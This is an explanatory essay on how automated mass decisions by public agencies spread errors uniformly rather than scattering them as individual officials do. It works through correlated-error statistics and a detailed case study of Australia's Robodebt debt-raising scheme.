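# Uniform Error in Automated Mass Decisions and Scattered Human Error

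## What changes when one rule replaces many officials

A mass decision is one that a public body makes repeatedly, under the same criteria, for a great many people, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit, how much tax a household owes, whether a debt exists, or who gets a permit. In 2024–25, for example, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) made 1.4 million advances, which are early payments to new claimants of Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, according to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*. By December 2025, about 8.34 million people were on Universal Credit, according to Nation.Cymru's *DWP extends deadline for benefits switch in effort to help vulnerable claimants*.

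Nobody can think each of these cases through from first principles, so the public body sets the criteria in advance, and an executor applies them to each case and carries out the result. The executor can be an official, a program or an AI system. For most of the twentieth century, large numbers of officials did this work. Replacing them with one program changes the cost and speed of the work. It also changes the pattern of mistakes, which is harder to see from outside.

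### One claim, two executors

Suppose a low-paid shop assistant claims a benefit that shrinks by one pound for each pound of other income. Last month her brother repaid £300 he had borrowed from her, and the money shows up in her bank account.

In an office of caseworkers, the one who gets the claimant's file sees the £300, wonders whether it counts as income, and writes to ask her about it. She sends a note from her brother. The caseworker isn't sure a note is enough, asks a colleague, and leaves the claim open until a supervisor has looked at it. The supervisor agrees that a repaid loan is not income, and the claimant gets the full award. A stricter caseworker in the same office would have counted the £300 without asking her about it.

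When a program decides the claim instead, she fills in an online form that has a box for money received that month but none for her brother's note. She enters 300, because she did receive it. The program subtracts it and sends the letter, and her award is £300 short. The program makes the same error that night for every other claimant with a repaid loan, and repeats it each month until someone complains, someone else understands the complaint, and a person with authority over the code changes it.

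The program replaced the office's labour cheaply, but the office had also provided safeguards against error. Caseworkers read the rule in different ways, so a single misreading rarely affected everyone. They could ask for evidence that the forms didn't cover. They also talked to each other, so someone might question a doubtful practice. And they could hold a case back rather than risk sending a wrong letter. Much of this is discretion, which is an official's authority to depart from the usual result, ask for more evidence or hold a case back.

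Officials did not always use their discretion kindly. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes the officials who once awarded Dutch student grants. They phoned students to ask how they were doing, called the dean about their progress, and estimated the income of shopkeeper parents who kept poor accounts. They also gave a girl less than a boy, reasoning that she could sew her own clothes. In some cases the head of the department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education.

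Forms can produce absurd results. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes an assessment for state-provided carers that included a question about foot problems. The assessor recorded none because the person was an amputee. A human reading the whole file would have immediately understood why, but the program had only the recorded answer.

### From the street to the system

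Bovens and Zouridis gave the standard description of this shift. They start from what the political scientist Michael Lipsky called "street-level bureaucrats", public employees who deal with citizens face to face and have real discretion over what they grant or impose. In a street-level bureaucracy, these employees handle each case and computers at most store the records. In a screen-level bureaucracy, the computer assesses the case and the official enters data or confirms its proposal. By the early 1980s, Dutch grant officers did little more than press a button to accept. In a system-level bureaucracy, no official handles an individual case unless the citizen objects. Dutch speeding fines were close to this stage by 2002. A camera photographed the number plate, a computer issued a fixed fine, and a prosecutor could no longer reduce it, even for a driver who proved that the road sign was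 missing. In their account, discretion moves to the system designers, legal staff and IT experts who turn a statute into code and must decide what its vague terms mean. Their decisions apply to everyone at once and can be wrong. The designers of the Dutch grant system, for example, coded the travel-expense provisions in a way that an administrative court refused to accept.

Bovens and Zouridis limited their account to large "decision-making factories" that process cases under detailed if/then law. They left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way. They also saw much to recommend the change, since a program's decision cannot depend on an official looking out of the window to see who came by car.

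### Scattered and uniform error

The office and the program in the loan example can both be wrong, and on a bad day the office may be wrong more often. They differ in how their mistakes relate to one another. Six terms make this difference clear.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scattered error | Mistakes that differ from one decider to the next and fall on different people for different reasons | One caseworker counts a repaid loan as income, another misreads a payslip, a third loses a form |
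| Uniform error | The same mistake in every case that shares a given feature, because one rule decides them all | The program counts every repaid loan as income |
| Bias | The average error in one direction | Awards come out £12 too low on average |
| Noise | Unwanted variation between judgments of similar cases | Two caseworkers read identical files and award £410 and £350 |
| Correlation across cases | The degree to which an error in one case makes the same error likely in others | If the program docks one claimant for a repaid loan, it will dock the next one too |
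| Correlation between checks | The degree to which a reviewer misses what the first decider got wrong | The reviewer learned the rule from the same faulty manual as the caseworker |

Noise partly overlaps with scattered error, and bias with uniform error. For example, a program might overpay everyone with weekly wages by £20 and underpay everyone with monthly wages by £20. If the groups are the same size, the average error is zero, so there is no overall bias. There is no noise either, because identical files always get identical answers. Yet every award is wrong, and an auditor who looked only at the average error would approve the program.

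Consistency is a real but narrow gain because it removes only one kind of arbitrariness. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* borrows a distinction from the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman. A decision can be arbitrary because the decider applies the criteria haphazardly, or because there is no good reason for the criteria. A coach who picks the track team by the colour of the runners' shoes every season is consistent, but still has no good reason for using that criterion.

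Staff who all follow the same instructions can also produce uniform error without a computer. DWP incorrectly recorded 26,000 carers as having received too much carer's allowance, and flawed guidance led it to pursue some of them wrongly for debt. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee heard that finding everyone affected would take about two years and a review of 200,000 cases, according to WiredGov's *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers*. How scattered officials' errors are therefore depends on how much the officials have in common, including their instructions.

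Correlation across cases determines how widely harm spreads, while correlation between checks determines how much a second review helps. The two can vary separately. For example, an agency could have a thousand independent caseworkers and a useless appeals desk, or a single program and a very good appeals desk.

### Wrong rule, wrong data, wrong execution

When a mass decision goes wrong, people tend to say "the system" failed. That can mean any of three things, and each needs a different repair.

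A rule is wrong when following it perfectly still produces a result that the law or the purpose of the scheme does not support. Counting a repaid loan as income is one example, and the Dutch travel-expense formula was another. Testing the code against its specification will not expose this kind of fault, because the code does what its designers intended.

A data error occurs when a sound rule is applied to false facts. A claimant may type 3,000 instead of 300, or the tax office's file may still list her old employer. CBS News' *The Trump administration says the food stamp program is rife with fraud* traces many payment errors in American food assistance to ordinary causes such as a job gained or lost, or a missing address. Such errors are usually scattered, affecting one household at a time, but they become uniform when a whole population's data come through one faulty feed.

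An execution error occurs when the rule and the data are both right but the official or program applies the rule incorrectly, for example because the official transposes two digits or the program has a bug. The textbook chapter's example is the British Post Office scandal, in which courts relied on flawed software to convict hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud over about twenty years. The software's execution error became a data error when courts accepted its figures as evidence.

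An error in translating law into code can be an error of execution or an error in the rule. It is an error of execution if the policy is clear and the programmer codes it wrongly. But if the policy is vague, the programmer has to choose a meaning and in effect writes a rule, perhaps without anybody in authority noticing. In practice, the kinds of error can be distinguished by what it takes to fix them. Bad data require a corrected record and a bug requires a patch, and both require a search for the cases already affected. A bad rule has to be changed by someone with the power to do so, and then every case it decided has to be reviewed.

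### How far automation had gone by November 2026

DWP confirmed that month that it was testing a machine-learning model, a program that derives its rule from past data, to help choose which Universal Credit claims go to a Targeted Case Review. These reviews check existing claims for fraud and mistakes. Stevens, in *DWP's Targeted Case Review*, reports that they are the most significant part of the department's counter-fraud plan, and Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026), in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, expect millions of claimants to go through one in the coming years. Staff decide the cases that the model picks, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. DWP will keep some of the selection criteria confidential, which it says protects the benefit system.

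The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group critical of the trial, found that only 21 per cent of reviews turn up a payment error, so roughly four in five fall on people whose payments were right. A model that selected cases better would spare many of them a review, but one that selected badly would consistently pick out the same kinds of people whose payments were right. The Lab says earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK.

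A minister had told the House of Commons on 22 October that the department does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). This is consistent with the trial if a review counts as an accuracy check rather than a fraud investigation. The minister was also asked for referral and outcome rates by protected characteristic (such as age, disability or race) but gave none.

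States in the US have a financial reason to reduce errors in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, or food stamps), which serves more than 37 million people. From October 2027, states with payment error rates of 6 per cent or more could have to pay between 5 and 15 per cent of the benefits themselves (WTOP News, *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates*, 2026). The national rate for fiscal 2025 was 10.62 per cent, counting both overpayments and underpayments. States have responded by buying software. *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* (Blake, 2026) reports that Nevada spent about $1 million on a system that assigns risk scores to possible errors, West Virginia spent nearly $900,000 on the same product, and Florida's legislature approved $4 million. Over three months, Michigan's tool reviewed 17,500 cases before approval and identified $150,000 in potential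 errors, a little under $9 per case. Michigan has not disclosed how often the tool flags a case wrongly, so outsiders cannot tell how well it works.

The incentive is also lopsided. A finance commentator pointed out to Blake that the headline error rate leaves out eligible people whom a state wrongly turned away, though a separate measure covers them. A state could therefore improve its score while denying help to eligible families. In Michigan, an earlier automated system, MiDAS, wrongly accused about 40,000 people of unemployment fraud in its first two years. A later state review of 22,000 fraud findings concluded that 93 per cent involved no fraud.

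In both countries a person still makes the final decision, so these are closer to screen-level than to system-level bureaucracies. But choosing whom to check is also a mass decision, and one rule now helps to make it. Human review may also be a weaker safeguard than the official statements suggest. Bovens and Zouridis cite research from 2000 by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson, who found the most errors where an expert system gave officials only partial support, because the officials relied on it too heavily. One old study of much simpler software can't establish whether the same happens in Michigan or at DWP, but it is a reason not to assume that human review catches the errors.

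### The order of the questions

Someone who has to approve or judge a handover from officials to a single rule does best to start by working out how many people an error reaches when deciders err independently, and how many when they share a rule. Robodebt, Australia's automated scheme for raising welfare debts, is a real case in which to trace this. The next step is to examine what officials get wrong and how much of it colleagues, reviewers and tribunals catch, a comparison that enthusiasts and critics both tend to skip. Figures for both sides make it possible to ask whether uniform error is worse than the same amount of scattered error, or only more visible. The practical problems are then how to find and stop a flawed rule, and how to tell whether a second system would catch the first one's mistakes or repeat them. The last and hardest case is a single AI system, far more capable than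 people, that both decides and acts, with no officials in between who could stop a wrong decision.

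## Calculating how errors add up when they are independent and when they are shared

An agency has 100,000 claims to decide, and each has a 2 per cent chance of being decided wrongly. On average, 2,000 claimants will get a wrong decision, whether several hundred caseworkers or one program decides the claims. How far the actual number can be from 2,000 depends on which of them does the work.

### From one case to the whole caseload

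Suppose there are N cases and each decision has probability p of being wrong. Each case scores 1 if the decision is wrong and 0 if it is right, so the number of errors is the sum of the scores. The expected score for each case is p. Expected values add whether or not the cases are independent, so the expected number of errors is Np, which here is 100,000 × 0.02 = 2,000.

The usual measure of the spread around that figure is the variance, the average squared distance from the expected value. Its square root, the standard deviation, is easier to interpret because it is measured in people. A single score is 1 − p away from its average with probability p, and p away with probability 1 − p, so its variance is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p).

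The variance of a sum has one term for each case and another for each pair of cases. The pair term, or covariance, measures how far two cases go wrong together. If r is the correlation across cases, and is the same for every pair, each covariance is r × p(1 − p). Each of the N cases pairs with N − 1 others, so there are N(N − 1) of these terms:

variance = Np(1 − p) + N(N − 1) × r × p(1 − p) = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

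*Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures* (Hisakado, Kitsukawa and Mori, 2008) gives the same formula for many kinds of yes-or-no events, including loan defaults and computer storage failures. A caseload of 100,000 has 100,000 single terms but nearly ten billion pair terms, so a very small r can dominate the result.

*Model Risk in Credit Risk* (2019) gives the chance that two given cases both go wrong as p² + r × p(1 − p), where p is the chance of an error in each case and r is the correlation between errors. If p is 2 per cent and the cases are unrelated, that chance is 4 in 10,000. With r = 0.01, it rises to about 6 in 10,000. After one wrong decision, the chance that the next is wrong rises from 2 per cent to just under 3 per cent, a difference too small to notice by comparing a few files.

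Correlations of this size are common in primary care research. *Clustering of continuous and binary outcomes at the general practice level* cites a survey of 1,039 estimates from primary care, most of which describe how alike the patients of one practice are. The typical estimate was 0.01, and the middle half were between 0 and 0.03. These estimates mostly concern patients' health and behaviour, so they cannot be used to estimate r in a benefits office.

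| Correlation across cases (r) | Expected errors | Variance, relative to independent cases | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2,000 | 1 | about 44 |
| 0.01 | 2,000 | about 1,001 | about 1,400 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 100,000 | 14,000 |

When r = 0, the number of errors follows a narrow bell curve. 95% of the time, it falls between about 1,910 and 2,090, so a manager can plan the appeals desk around that range.

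With r = 0.01, the distribution is wide and lopsided. Under a common assumption about its shape, which the next part explains, the most likely result is only about 1,000 errors. There is a 5% chance of fewer than about 360 errors and a 5% chance of more than about 4,700.

When r = 1, every case has the same outcome, so there is a 98 per cent chance that nobody is harmed and a 2 per cent chance that all 100,000 people are. The expected number harmed is still 2,000, although that exact number can never occur.

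In a large caseload, negative correlation can hardly make a mistake in one place reduce the chance of mistakes elsewhere. *Sums of Possibly Associated Bernoulli Variables* (2014) includes a short proof that a correlation common to all pairs cannot fall below −1/(N − 1), where N is the number of cases. For 100,000 cases, that limit is about −0.00001.

### Where the correlation comes from

A program's errors are correlated even though it doesn't look at one claimant's file to decide another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains the same pattern among voters through common causes. Jurors who never speak to each other still hear the same witnesses and sit in the same hot courtroom. If one juror gets the verdict wrong, that is some evidence that the testimony was misleading, which makes it more likely that the others got it wrong too. Once the common causes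 are known, one juror's mistake provides no further information about another's.

For a mass decision, the quality of the rule is a common cause. Suppose an agency is about to launch a program without knowing how good its rule is. There is a 90 per cent chance that the rule is sound and is wrong in 1 per cent of cases, and a 10 per cent chance that it has a flaw and is wrong in 11 per cent. The average error rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2 per cent, as before. Suppose also that, whichever version of the rule the agency has, errors in different cases are independent.

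If the rule is sound, there will be about 1,000 errors, give or take a few dozen. If it has the flaw, there will be about 11,000, with a standard deviation of about 99. Before launch, the agency doesn't know whether the rule has the flaw, so the standard deviation of the total is 3,000. Nearly all of that comes from uncertainty about the rule rather than chance in individual cases.

The link to r takes two steps. For a rule with error rate Q, the chance that two given decisions are both wrong is Q². Averaged over the possible values of Q, this is p² plus the variance of Q. Comparing that with the earlier expression for the same chance, p² + r × p(1 − p), gives:

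r = variance of Q / [p(1 − p)]

In the example, the variance of Q is 0.0009 and p(1 − p) is 0.0196, so r is about 0.046. It would be 0 if the agency knew the error rate exactly, and 1 if the rate could only be 0 or 100 per cent. Careful testing before launch lowers r by narrowing the range of error rates the rule might have. Finding out that the rate is 11 per cent also removes the uncertainty, but 11,000 people will still get wrong decisions unless someone repairs the rule.

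This account of r applies beyond the two-version example. Hisakado and colleagues point to a theorem by Bruno de Finetti. If the order of the cases does not affect the probabilities, and the sequence of cases could continue indefinitely, then the errors behave exactly as if someone had first drawn a hidden error rate and then decided every case independently at that rate. A common choice for the hidden rate is a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The number of errors then follows a beta-binomial distribution, with correlation r = 1/(α + β + 1). The figures above for r = 0.01 use this model, with α = 1.98 and β = 97.02.

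An office also has hidden error rates, but each caseworker has a separate one. Suppose 100 caseworkers each decide 1,000 claims, and each caseworker independently has a 90 per cent chance of a 1 per cent error rate and a 10 per cent chance of an 11 per cent rate. Errors are correlated within one caseworker's pile but not between piles, so the bracket in the variance formula becomes 1 + 999r instead of 1 + 99,999r. The standard deviation falls from 3,000 to about 300. About ten caseworkers will have the 11 per cent rate, and the total number of errors will be close to 2,000.

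The reduction in spread depends on the caseworkers' error rates being independent. If all 100 work from the same faulty guidance, as in the carer's allowance case, their errors become partly correlated again. If they all followed the guidance exactly, the office would have the same spread as the program.

### The effective number of independent decisions

People often expect errors to average out over a large caseload. They do when errors are independent, since the share of wrong decisions then has a variance of p(1 − p)/N, which shrinks as N grows. Correlation multiplies that variance by 1 + (N − 1)r. The caseload therefore averages out only as well as a smaller number of independent decisions would:

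effective number = N / [1 + (N − 1)r]

For 100,000 cases and r = 0.01, the effective number of decisions is just under 100. Another 900,000 cases would barely raise it, because it can never exceed 1/r, which is 100 here. At r = 1, the effective number is 1, because the agency has in effect made one decision and applied it to everyone. In the example of the rule of unknown quality, the program makes about 22 effective decisions, and the office of 100 separate caseworkers makes about 2,100.

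Medical researchers use the same calculation to plan trials. Killip, Mahfoud and Pearce (2004), in *What Is an Intracluster Correlation Coefficient?*, describe a study in which four physicians each recruited 32 patients. With a correlation of 0.017 between patients of the same physician, the 128 patients provided only as much information as 84 independent ones. If 32 physicians had recruited four patients each, the 128 patients would have provided as much information as 122 independent ones. Adding physicians helped more than adding patients per physician, just as adding separate caseworkers steadies an office's total more than giving each caseworker more cases.

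The formula also applies to several checks of one case, which might fail at once. N is then the number of checks, and r is the correlation between their errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to judge the logical relation between pairs of sentences. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine models were worth 2.18 independent votes. Adding more models with similar correlation could not raise that above about 2.6. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a panel of ten models was worth 3.51 independent votes.

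The effective number describes how uncertain the total number of errors is before anyone knows the quality of the rule. A low effective number doesn't limit how many people the rule can harm, and audits are still useful when it is low. Once a program is running, its error rate is fixed, and if errors then fall independently, a random sample of 1,000 decisions measures that rate as precisely as 1,000 independent cases would. But the sample gives little idea of how good the agency's next rule will be.

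### A flaw that affects only some people

When a rule fails only the people with a particular feature, such as a repaid loan, the overall error rate is an average of two very different rates:

overall error = (share with the feature × error rate among them) + (share without it × error rate among the rest)

Suppose an office decides 100,000 cases and gets 2 per cent of them wrong. A program replaces it and errs in only 1 per cent of the 99,500 ordinary cases, but in all 500 cases where the claimant has a repaid loan. It makes 995 + 500 = 1,495 errors. Overall accuracy, the usual measure, rises from 98 to about 98.5 per cent, even though the program's accuracy for people with a repaid loan is zero.

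Repeated decisions widen the gap between the two patterns. Suppose claimants get a new decision every month, with 2,000 errors each time. If the errors are independent from month to month, about 21,500 different people will receive at least one wrong payment over a year, and most of them will receive only one. If a program instead makes errors on the same 2,000 people each month, each of them will receive twelve wrong payments. Both systems make 24,000 wrong payments, but this total alone doesn't show whether the concentrated pattern is worse. In the second case the monthly total also never changes, so a manager watching only that total would see nothing unusual.

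The same people can lose out across organisations as well as across months. In an algorithmic monoculture, many deciders use the same algorithm or algorithms that share components. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) describes how this can expose the same people to consistent errors, and cites Creel and Hellman's argument that exclusion on this scale is unfair even when overall accuracy is high. If one employer's software misreads an applicant, the applicant can usually try another employer, but that helps little if the next one uses the same software.

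### How harm accumulates before anyone notices

So far the caseload has had a fixed size. In practice a flawed rule keeps deciding cases until someone stops it, so the damage also depends on speed and on detection delay, the time from the first wrong decision to the moment someone able to stop the rule knows it is wrong:

accumulated wrong decisions = cases per week × share decided wrongly × detection delay in weeks

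An agency is reviewing a million existing claims under a rule that gives the wrong answer in 2 per cent of them. Its office reviews 1,000 claims a week, and a program would review 20,000. In both cases, nobody with the power to stop the review learns of the flaw for 26 weeks.

| | Office | Program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claims reviewed per week | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Wrong decisions per week | 20 | 400 |
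| Detection delay | 26 weeks | 26 weeks |
| Wrong decisions by then | 520 | 10,400 |

The rule is equally bad in both columns, and the program does twenty times the damage only because it is twenty times as fast. If the rule were good, the same speed would benefit claimants by shortening their wait.

The assumption of equal detection delays may not hold. If the agency notices a flaw only after a certain number of complaints, a faster program will reach that number sooner. If 520 wrong decisions were enough for the agency to notice the flaw, the program would make them in 1.3 weeks and the two totals would be equal. But much of the delay does not depend on the program's speed, because a claimant has to open the letter, work out that it is wrong and file an appeal, and a tribunal has to schedule a hearing. With a delay of 50 weeks or more, the program would finish all one million claims, and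 make all 20,000 errors, before anyone could intervene.

### What the calculation leaves out

A wrong decision counts as one error whether the claimant loses £5 or her home. To compare harms, an agency has to weight errors by their size and count underpayments and overpayments separately. The calculation also takes the error rate, p, as given. The office and the program had the same p above to show the effect of correlation, but real rates may differ a good deal, and an office that catches half of its mistakes before sending its letters has a lower p than the error rate in its first drafts.

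Even when p and r are both correct, they don't determine the shape of the distribution. Hisakado and colleagues plot several distributions with identical values of both, and the shapes differ drastically. In one of their models, applied to the running example with r = 0.01, the rule nearly always makes about 1,980 errors but has roughly a 1 in 4,900 chance of getting all 100,000 cases wrong. The standard deviation is about 1,400, the same as for the lopsided curve described earlier. An official who had planned for a bad year of 5,000 errors would almost always be prepared, but in the rare bad case would face 20 times that number.

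An agency can't easily tell from past data which error distribution it faces. *Modeling Sums of Exchangeable Binary Variables* (2020) notes that the beta-binomial model needs two assumptions that nobody can verify for a finite set of cases: that the cases could belong to an endless sequence of the same kind, and that the hidden rate follows a beta distribution. In practice, estimating r also requires error rates from many comparable rules, and an agency that has launched only one program has only one such rule, even if the program has decided millions of cases.

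The formula also gives every pair of cases the same correlation, although two claimants with repaid loans share far more risk than two chosen at random. Calculating separately for each group that a rule might treat differently is safer, if the agency can guess which groups those are. The formula for accumulated harm also simplifies by holding the weekly caseload and the error share constant. A rule can become wrong when the law or the economy changes, and a program can keep making wrong decisions for weeks after the right person has learned of the flaw.

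## Tracing one flawed rule through a population: Robodebt

Robodebt was the nickname for an Australian scheme that demanded money back from people who had received welfare payments. It ran from 2015 to 2019. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which ran the payments service Centrelink, compared the income people had declared with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. When the two did not match, DHS asked the person to explain, and it often billed people for debts they did not owe.

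The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by former judge Catherine Holmes, established how this happened. According to the overview of its report, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), DHS first planned to review 866,857 possible overpayments from the financial years 2010–11 to 2012–13. Later budgets added the years up to 2017–18. The government expected the package containing the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years, most of it from these reviews.

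### How averaging turned correct figures into a debt

Under Australian social security law, these benefits depend on what a person actually earns in each fortnight. The tax data gave only the total an employer had paid and the period it covered, which the employer could state as loosely as "the financial year". To get fortnightly figures, DHS divided the total evenly among the fortnights in that period, a method known as income averaging.

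A hypothetical woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefit. She correctly declares zero earnings for each fortnight on benefit, and her employer correctly reports A$26,000 for the year. In this example, she can earn A$100 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and loses 50 cents of benefit for each dollar above that.

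| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | Full rate |
| Supposed overpayment per fortnight | None | A$450 |

The A$450 is (1,000 − 100) × 0.50. She owes nothing but gets a bill for 13 × A$450 = A$5,850. DHS also added a 10 per cent penalty, called a "recovery fee", to many debts, which would bring hers to A$6,435.

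Deanna Amato, who later took the government to court, had a similar year. She told the Commission, in evidence quoted by Austaxpolicy, that she had worked full time for six months and then stopped to study on a student payment, and that DHS had spread her wages over the whole year.

The fault would not affect someone who earns A$1,000 in all 26 fortnights, because her average equals her actual income. If she declared that income honestly there is no discrepancy, and if she declared nothing the program calculates the right debt. Testing the program only on steady wages would therefore not have revealed the fault. The woman who worked only 13 fortnights would also have avoided her false debt of several thousand dollars if her employer had given exact dates, because DHS would then have spread her A$26,000 over only those fortnights.

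Averaging could also make a debt too small. Suppose a man earns A$1,000 a fortnight during 13 fortnights on benefit and hides it, then neither works nor claims for the rest of the year. His true overpayment is A$5,850. Averaged over the year, his wages come to A$500 a fortnight, so he is billed only 13 × A$200 = A$2,600. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against federal agencies, described complaints involving errors in both directions. People whose debts were too small had no reason to complain about the amount.

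Few of the people the scheme targeted had steady earnings. An Austaxpolicy article by a researcher who analysed departmental data for the Commission examined recipients who had some income between 2010–11 and 2018–19. The share whose income was stable over a financial year ranged from less than 3 per cent on youth payments to between 5 and 10 per cent on parenting payments. More than 80 per cent of those with variable income had periods when it differed from their average by more than A$200 a fortnight. Governments had encouraged this pattern by amending the law more than 20 times since 1980 to get recipients into part-time and casual work.

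In the earlier example of the repaid loan, the program failed one claimant in 200, so its overall accuracy still looked good. Averaging failed on irregular income, which nearly every working recipient had. Not everyone with an irregular income ended up with a false debt, since some sent in payslips and some really had been overpaid. But averaging alone could not identify who had been overpaid.

### Averaging by hand

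DHS had matched its records against tax data for years before Robodebt. According to Glenn's report, the matching produced roughly 300,000 discrepancies a year. DHS ranked them by risk and investigated about 20,000 of the most suspicious. A compliance officer read the file and contacted the recipient, and if that did not resolve the discrepancy, required the employer to supply detailed pay information. DHS could raise a debt only after this investigation.

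The Commission found that these officers sometimes averaged income, but only in limited circumstances, often after the recipient had agreed that the figure reflected their actual earnings. Its overview doesn't count these cases, so we can't tell from it how many older debts were wrong for the same reason. A recipient's agreement is also weak evidence when they are trying to remember a casual job from two years before. In *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (2024), Justice Kyrou, then president of the tribunal that reviewed welfare decisions, described averaging as legally permissible only as a last resort in very rare circumstances.

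DHS changed the rule a year before it launched the program. From July 2015, in what it called an interim process, officers manually applied the approach that the software would later automate.

| | Before July 2015 | July 2015 to mid-2016 | From July 2016 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who processed the case | Officer | Officer | Program, with as little staff involvement as possible |
| If the recipient did not answer | Officer could get pay details from the employer | DHS relied on the tax data | DHS relied on the tax data |
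| Volume | About 20,000 reviews a year | 100,000 discrepancies | About 783,000 reviews planned for 2016–17 |

The middle column separates the flaw in the rule from the effect of automation. Human officers working case by case were already applying a rule that would have billed the woman in the example A$5,850. They made a uniform error without automation, as DWP staff did when they followed faulty guidance on carer's allowance.

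Automation was still part of the reason for the change. Asking employers for pay records takes staff time, and the Commission found that the predicted savings depended on taking people out of the process. DHS wanted a process that didn't need staff to make enquiries, so it adopted a rule that required none. A better program could have sent every unexplained discrepancy to an officer instead of averaging income, but it would not have produced the savings the government had already included in its budget.

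### What multiplied the harm

Accounts of Robodebt often compare two figures that count different things: 20,000 checks a year under the old system and 20,000 a week under the new one. Both appear in the Commission's overview. The yearly figure counts files that an officer reviewed. The weekly figure counts the first letters telling people about a discrepancy, which DHS sent at that rate once the online system went into full operation in September 2016. Taken at face value, the rate rose 52-fold, but the department planned 783,000 reviews for 2016–17, about 39 times the old number. It did not keep up the peak rate for a full year because it paused the online system in January 2017 while it made improvements, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). Even so, DHS sent debt notices under the online system to 126,571 people in 2016, more than six times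 the number it used to review in a year.

The extra cases were also weaker. Officers had been selecting the 20,000 most suspicious of 300,000 discrepancies, and DHS was now going back for the rest. The Royal Commission pointed out that a discrepancy doesn't necessarily mean an overpayment, and that the files already reviewed had probably yielded most of the money. Processing the remaining discrepancies without an enquiry therefore raised both the number of cases per week and the share decided wrongly.

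Before 2015, an officer who got no reply could write to the employer to find out what had happened. DHS stopped using that power. It also deliberately left its compliance team's telephone number out of the letters to push people online, and told staff to direct callers there too. A Centrelink worker told a journalist in January 2017 that officers were not allowed to check the program's results against evidence the person had already provided, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*.

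Recipients now had to prove that they owed nothing, for periods up to five years earlier, although the department's own website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Some recipients' former employers had closed, and other recipients did not want a former boss to learn that they had been on welfare. Many never got the letter because DHS sent it to the last address it held, and people who had left benefits years earlier had often moved.

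DHS averaged the income of people who did not reply to its letter, but it could also average the income of people who replied honestly. The letter asked people to go online and confirm the employer's figures, and many did because the annual total was correct. Nobody warned them that DHS would then spread that total over the period the employer had stated and bill them for the resulting debt.

DHS had evidence of what would happen from its 2015 pilots, in which only about 40 per cent of people made contact. According to the extracts published by Self Employed Australia, the Commission concluded that at full scale about 60 per cent of reviews could be expected to end in probably inaccurate debts, because the debts would rest on averaging. The actual share was higher: by 27 January 2017, DHS had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, which its figures put at 76 per cent of those who had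 been through the online system. That implies a total of about 131,000 people, close to the number who had received debt notices by the end of 2016, so the percentage probably excludes people who had received only a first letter.

Collection was largely automatic too. DHS could take the money from current benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts, and the program generated most of the orders to banks and the tax office. Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse in Melbourne who had just finished maternity leave, lost A$11,500 from her account overnight in 2017, even though she had agreed to a payment plan. The loss left her unable to afford medical care for her daughter, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026). The Commission knew of a number of people who died by suicide after DHS raised debts against them. It found that the deaths may have led to reviews of the individual cases, but none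 led either department to examine the scheme as a whole.

### Who noticed, and why it went on

Officials knew about the flaw before the first letter went out. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, which required actual fortnightly income. Policy staff added that debts calculated this way might be wrong. In February 2015, the social services minister, Scott Morrison, received a briefing that said the plan would need new legislation. He approved further work on it, including work on the legal change. By early March, the proposal for Cabinet stated that no legislation was required. It did not mention averaging, and it falsely stated that the way DHS assessed income would not change. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March as part of a budget submission with 51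 proposals from the same portfolio.

After the full rollout, the warnings became public. In December 2016, the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, wrote to the human services minister, Alan Tudge, explaining what was wrong with averaging. Newspapers ran many stories about people with demonstrably false debts. The Centrelink worker's account reached Tudge on 10 January 2017, and within 15 minutes he had dictated a reply to the journalist that did not address incorrect debts. In February, staff member Colleen Taylor emailed the head of DHS, Kathryn Campbell, about a "very dramatic change" in how the department assessed income, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*.

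Some of these complaints were about faults that DHS could fix without giving up averaging. The program sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it counted wages twice when it failed to match an employer's name. These execution errors made the scheme look like a sound idea with a bad computer system, and the department responded by rewriting letters and improving the website.

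The Ombudsman's investigation in early 2017 was the best early chance to stop the scheme. DSS first gave the investigators a 2017 legal opinion that supported averaging as a last resort and cited no statute or case. When they pressed for earlier advice, DSS handed over the 2014 opinion and said DHS had since changed the process to let people correct the tax data. That was untrue, because the plan had always included that step. The Ombudsman's office decided not to question the legal basis of averaging in its report.

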